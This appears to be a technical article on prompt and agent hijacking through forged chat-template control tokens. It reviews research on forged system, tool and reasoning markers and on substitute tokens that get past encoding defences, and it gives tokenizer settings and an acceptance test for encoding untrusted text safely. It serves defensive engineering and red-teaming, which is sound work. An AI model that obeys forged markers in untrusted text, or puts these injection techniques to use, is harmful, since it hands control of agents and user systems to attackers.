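Style also changed what models did. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests that imitated the style of the target model's private reasoning. Each forgery contained an excuse for complying, and absurd excuses worked about as well as plausible ones. When another model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic phrasing, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

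These results show that an attacker can do a great deal without any control token, and that genuine markers around untrusted text do not reliably contain it. They do not measure how much a forged reserved id would add, because the researchers varied a marker's wording but not its encoding. Style cannot explain the 58-point gap on Llama-3.1, where the wording was identical, so a model can respond to both a marker's wording and its encoding.

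In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), Deng, Wu and colleagues describe a program they built to search for effective forged templates. They used it to find 70 vulnerabilities in a test of 942 commercial agents. In one case, a forged template in the comments on a public web page gave the attacker full control of a victim's cloud desktop.

To find out why forged templates work, Deng and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B on cases where the forged template had succeeded and a plain injection had failed. Splitting the role markers into single characters lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%, while removing the markers' brackets lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax rather than particular control tokens.

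Zhan and colleagues reply that the measure was already at its ceiling. On their own Qwen3-8B cases, the probability also hardly moved, falling from 99.998% to 99.860%. But when they let the model write its full output, the same splitting cut the attack success rate by 54 percentage points. On Llama-3.1, where the probability started lower, even Deng's measure fell from 96% to 56%. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Zhan's version of the measure misses cases where the model would have called no tool. The researchers write the start of a tool call and check only which tool the model names.

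This reply shows that the measure can hide a large effect, but not how large the effect was in Deng's experiment, because Zhan and colleagues used their own forged text and did not rerun the template that Deng's program had found. Deng's result for the brackets still holds, and it agrees with Zhan's finding that Qwen3-8B responds strongly to a marker's spelling.

The disagreement therefore stems largely from the choice of model. Deng and colleagues tested the encoding only on Qwen3-8B, the one model of Zhan's four on which the visible text matters most. On the other three, the reserved ids account for most of what the forged template adds. Neither result predicts how an untested model will behave, but a developer running one can measure this by sending the same forged markers in both encodings and comparing the attack's success rates.

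## Encoding untrusted text safely, and testing that it worked

Software that calls a tokenizer can reject text that contains markers, delete the markers, or encode them as ordinary characters. Only ordinary encoding keeps what the user wrote, but the library settings for it don't cover every case, and a developer can easily apply them to the wrong part of the prompt.

### Rejecting or deleting marker text

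OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, by default rejects text that spells out a control token. Before encoding anything, the `encode` function in *core.py* searches the text for every control token that the caller has not explicitly allowed and raises an error at the first match. This is safe because no reserved id can get through.

Rejecting text that contains a marker also blocks harmless documents, as users of the coding assistants found. A single tutorial on tokenizers that quotes a marker makes a whole `encode_batch` call fail. A hurried developer can then introduce the vulnerability by following the error message's first suggestion, which is to add the marker to `allowed_special`. This turns the marker text into a control token. Rejection suits short fields such as names and order numbers, where marker text has no legitimate use.

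Deleting the markers avoids the errors but changes what users wrote. If someone asks what the end-of-text marker does, the model receives the question without the marker. The software cannot undo the deletion later because a marker and an empty string give the same output, as Zhan and colleagues point out about one such filter.

A filter that scans the text only once can create a new marker. If the marker were STOP, the filter would remove the STOP in the middle of STSTOPOP, and the remaining ST and OP would join to form another. Repeating the scan until it finds nothing solves this, but may remove even more text. The filter also has to run after the application joins its fields, because it would miss a marker split between the end of a title and the start of a paragraph if it checked each separately.

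### Settings for ordinary encoding

The main calls in OpenAI's tiktoken and in transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, treat marker text as follows.

| Library | Call | Result for marker text |
|---|---|---|
| tiktoken | `encode(text)` | Error |
| tiktoken | `encode(text, allowed_special="all")` | Reserved id |
| tiktoken | `encode(text, disallowed_special=())` | Ordinary tokens |
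| tiktoken | `encode_ordinary(text)` | Ordinary tokens |
| transformers | `encode(text)` | Reserved id |
| transformers | `encode(text, split_special_tokens=True)` | Ordinary tokens, but only if the configuration declares the token special |

In tiktoken, `disallowed_special=()` only turns off the error raised when text contains a marker. `allowed_special`, which is empty by default, controls whether marker text becomes a control token. `encode_ordinary` is safer because it has no such parameter to set wrongly. Developers should check `encode_to_numpy` before using it on untrusted text. In one published copy of tiktoken, this function passes the full set of control tokens to the encoder regardless of what the caller has allowed, so with the error turned off it would apparently produce control token ids.

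Hugging Face added `split_special_tokens` in version 4.32.0, in August 2023. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*, the option is off by default and changes the tokenizer's internal state, so loading a separate copy for untrusted text is prudent. Developers may confuse it with `add_special_tokens=False`, which only stops the tokenizer from adding its own tokens, such as one for the beginning of the text. With that setting alone, marker text inside the string still becomes a control token.

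### Why trusted and untrusted text need separate calls

A developer might be tempted to turn on ordinary encoding for the whole prompt after the chat template has joined it. But the tokenizer would then split the developer's own markers as well, and the model would receive a conversation without any real turn boundaries. The software has to encode each part while it still knows who wrote it, and then join the lists of ids instead of the strings. With tiktoken, and a vocabulary that includes the template's markers, this takes three calls:

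```python
ids = (
    enc.encode(before, allowed_special="all")
    + enc.encode_ordinary(user_text)
    + enc.encode(after, allowed_special="all")
)
```

`before` holds everything that comes before the user's message in the template, and `after` holds everything that follows it. In the forged request about the capital of France, the markers the user typed would become ordinary tokens, while the template's markers on either side would keep their reserved ids. The two trusted strings must not contain any untrusted text. If the developer's instruction includes the user's name, for example, the name needs its own call to `encode_ordinary`.

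Some software goes further and never writes its control tokens as text. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.tokenizers._tiktoken*, from a library for training language models, encodes all text with `allowed_special=set()` and `disallowed_special=()`, then adds the begin and end tokens by ID.

Encoding the parts in separate calls can make the prompt slightly longer, because byte-pair encoding can no longer merge characters across the boundary between two parts. Zhan and colleagues measured this on 120 prompts each for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. When the untrusted text contained no split markers, the separately encoded prompt was at most one token longer.

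Many developers leave the encoding to `apply_chat_template`, the transformers function that turns a list of messages into token ids. This function doesn't protect message content. In version 5 of the library, the code in *tokenization utils base* joins all the messages into one string and encodes that string in a single call. In August 2024 Willison wrote that the function should handle marker text correctly, but that he would like to see confirmation.

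None of the function's parameters solves this. Passing `split_special_tokens=True` to the tokenizer through `tokenizer_kwargs` splits the template's markers too. The function `encode_message_with_chat_template` handles one message at a time, but it calls `apply_chat_template` and so has the same fault. Hugging Face's chat template guide calls tokenizing inside `apply_chat_template` "usually the safer option", but only because it avoids duplicate begin and end tokens.

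One workaround is to replace each untrusted message with a random placeholder, run the template, cut the resulting string at the placeholders, and encode the pieces separately. Some templates trim or rewrite messages, so the developer should use harmless text to check that the result matches the normal output.

### Two designs that keep track of the source

llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own hardware, has a template engine that can record which characters came from the input. Its undated README calls this "input marking". Each string carries a flag, `is_input`, and when the template appends a user's message to its own text, the engine stores the two as separate parts with separate flags. The output is a list of parts instead of one string. In the README's example, a user's message contains a false system turn, and the whole forgery stays inside a single part marked as input.

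The developer must turn the feature on by calling `global_from_json` with `mark_input = true`. The engine only tracks which parts of the text are input, so the application that calls the tokenizer must use ordinary encoding for those parts. Some templates also need changes. If a template builds a marker by putting brackets around a message's role name, the role name counts as input and the marker will not work, which is inconvenient but safe.

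Under the README's rule for operations that split or join strings, the result is marked as input only if every part was. This case is less safe, because a template that applies such an operation to a mix of its own text and a user's text could produce an unmarked string containing untrusted text. Simple concatenation doesn't have this problem, so developers should check the templates they use for the other operations.

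Zhan and colleagues built a "source-aware encoder", which assumes that the developer can label the untrusted parts of a prompt. It encodes trusted parts normally and untrusted parts with a copy of the tokenizer that omits only the step that matches control tokens. The copy uses the same rules for dividing text into words and merging characters. The encoder needs no training, and its token ids decode to exactly the original text.

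On text without markers, this encoder should behave like the standard one. Zhan and colleagues confirmed this on 562 harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks, where the encoder changed no tokens for any of the three models tested. They also ran an agent on 57 harmless tasks, and it completed 69.0% with the encoder and 64.9% without it. The difference is probably noise, and the test was too small to detect a change of less than about 14 percentage points, so the identical token ids are better evidence that the encoder does no harm.

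### Gaps in the library settings

Hugging Face's `split_special_tokens` affects only tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Many configurations do not declare their tool-protocol tokens special, even though they are control tokens in practice. If a web page or tool result contains the text of one of these tokens, the tokenizer can still convert it to the reserved id, even with the option turned on.

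To find out how common this is, Zhan and colleagues tested the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face's hub that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. They encoded every added token with and without the option, and checked that an attacker could get the token's id into a prompt by writing its text in a message. The 400 models had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option left at least one tool-protocol token intact, with a median of four. This count includes the markers around a model's private reasoning.

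Qwen3 leaves six such tokens intact and DeepSeek-V3.1 leaves 13, while Llama-3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss leave none. Zhan and colleagues used only these tokens to forge a second tool response in four affected models. The reserved ids raised the attack's success rate by 9 to 20 points. On every model, forging a tool response had a success rate 18 to 51 points lower than forging a system turn, so the option still removes the more dangerous markers. But it still lets attackers forge tool responses, the channel through which agents read most of their untrusted text.

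A developer who discovers this may try to bypass the matching step by calling the inner byte-pair encoder directly, but that skips other steps too. Zhan and colleagues found that the direct call drops leading spaces, loses accents stored as separate characters, and returns an empty list for emoji. It raises no error and works correctly on marker text, which consists of plain keyboard characters, so a test that contains only markers will not reveal these failures.

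Moonshot's Kimi-K2 model needs a different remedy. In most tokenizers, the reserved ids lie outside the base vocabulary, so byte-pair encoding cannot produce them once the matching step is removed. Kimi-K2, however, has five tool-protocol ids inside its base vocabulary. For this case, Zhan and colleagues choose the division of the text into known tokens that uses the fewest tokens and no reserved ids. Such a division always exists because the vocabulary includes all 256 single bytes. On Kimi-K2, this method excluded all five ids and preserved the text exactly. But the shortest division may differ from the tokenizer's usual one, and the tests on harmless tool output did not include Kimi-K2.

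### An attacker who looks for substitutes

Ordinary encoding keeps reserved ids out of untrusted text, but an attacker can replace the marker with other text that has a similar effect.

Zhan and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains by searching for such text. They first tried six simple respellings of the markers, chosen in advance. Then they tried 115 to 133 candidates per model on one set of cases and used the best on a separate set.

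| Model | No defence | Defended, six respellings | Defended, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

On every model except Qwen3-8B, the best substitute was an everyday token whose vector lies close to the marker's. On Llama-3.1, the search raised the success rate from 52.8% to 92.2%, so the defence lowered this attacker's success rate by less than six percentage points. *MetaBreak* (2025) also found that removing markers is not enough to stop such attacks. Correct encoding therefore stops anyone who copies a marker from a model's documentation, but gives little protection against someone who can study the model's vectors and try many candidates, as anyone can with an open model.

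Stopping the remaining attacks requires changes to the model itself. StruQ (Sizhe Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ignore instructions inside the data it receives. ASIDE (Egor Zverev and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's architecture to separate instructions from data at the layer that converts tokens to vectors. Such methods can help against instructions in plain words, which no tokenizer setting affects, but they offer no comparable guarantee. Zhan and colleagues note that recent defences have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. They suggest testing models like StruQ's with the same text in both encodings, to see whether training has weakened the reserved markers' effect or only the model's response to familiar wording.

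### An acceptance test

A test of the encoding has to examine token ids rather than text. Zhan and colleagues checked every prompt in their experiments before running it, and most of their checks also suit ordinary applications.

1. List the markers from the tokenizer's own files. Include added tokens that the configuration does not declare special and any reserved ids in the base vocabulary. The slides by Ding and colleagues are a useful reminder of the range, which includes text boundaries, gaps for the model to fill in, roles, image placeholders and reserved tokens with no assigned use.
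2. Encode each marker with the unsafe settings and confirm that a reserved id appears. Otherwise a misspelt marker would pass every later check.
3. Send each marker through the complete application and inspect the ids that reach the model. The untrusted part should contain no reserved id. The ids on either side should be the same as when the message is harmless, which confirms that the template's own markers still work.
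4. Decode the untrusted part and compare it with the original, byte for byte. The test text should include a leading space, an emoji and a letter with its accent stored separately. Text without markers should also produce the same ids as the standard encoder. In tiktoken, one harmless exception is invalid Unicode, which the library replaces before encoding.
5. Repeat the test for user messages, retrieved documents and tool results, because the software may handle each differently.
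6. Ask the model to write a marker, and then continue the conversation. If the output contains a reserved id, the server should stop or handle it deliberately, and not carry on into an unrelated document as in Carlini's case. If the model spells the marker in ordinary tokens, the danger comes one turn later, when the template puts the saved reply into the next prompt and the tokenizer scans it. Earlier replies therefore need ordinary encoding too.
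7. Submit a harmless tutorial on tokenizers that quotes several markers, and ask the model to summarise it and repeat one of the markers exactly. The application should accept the document, and the marker should still be there in the answer.
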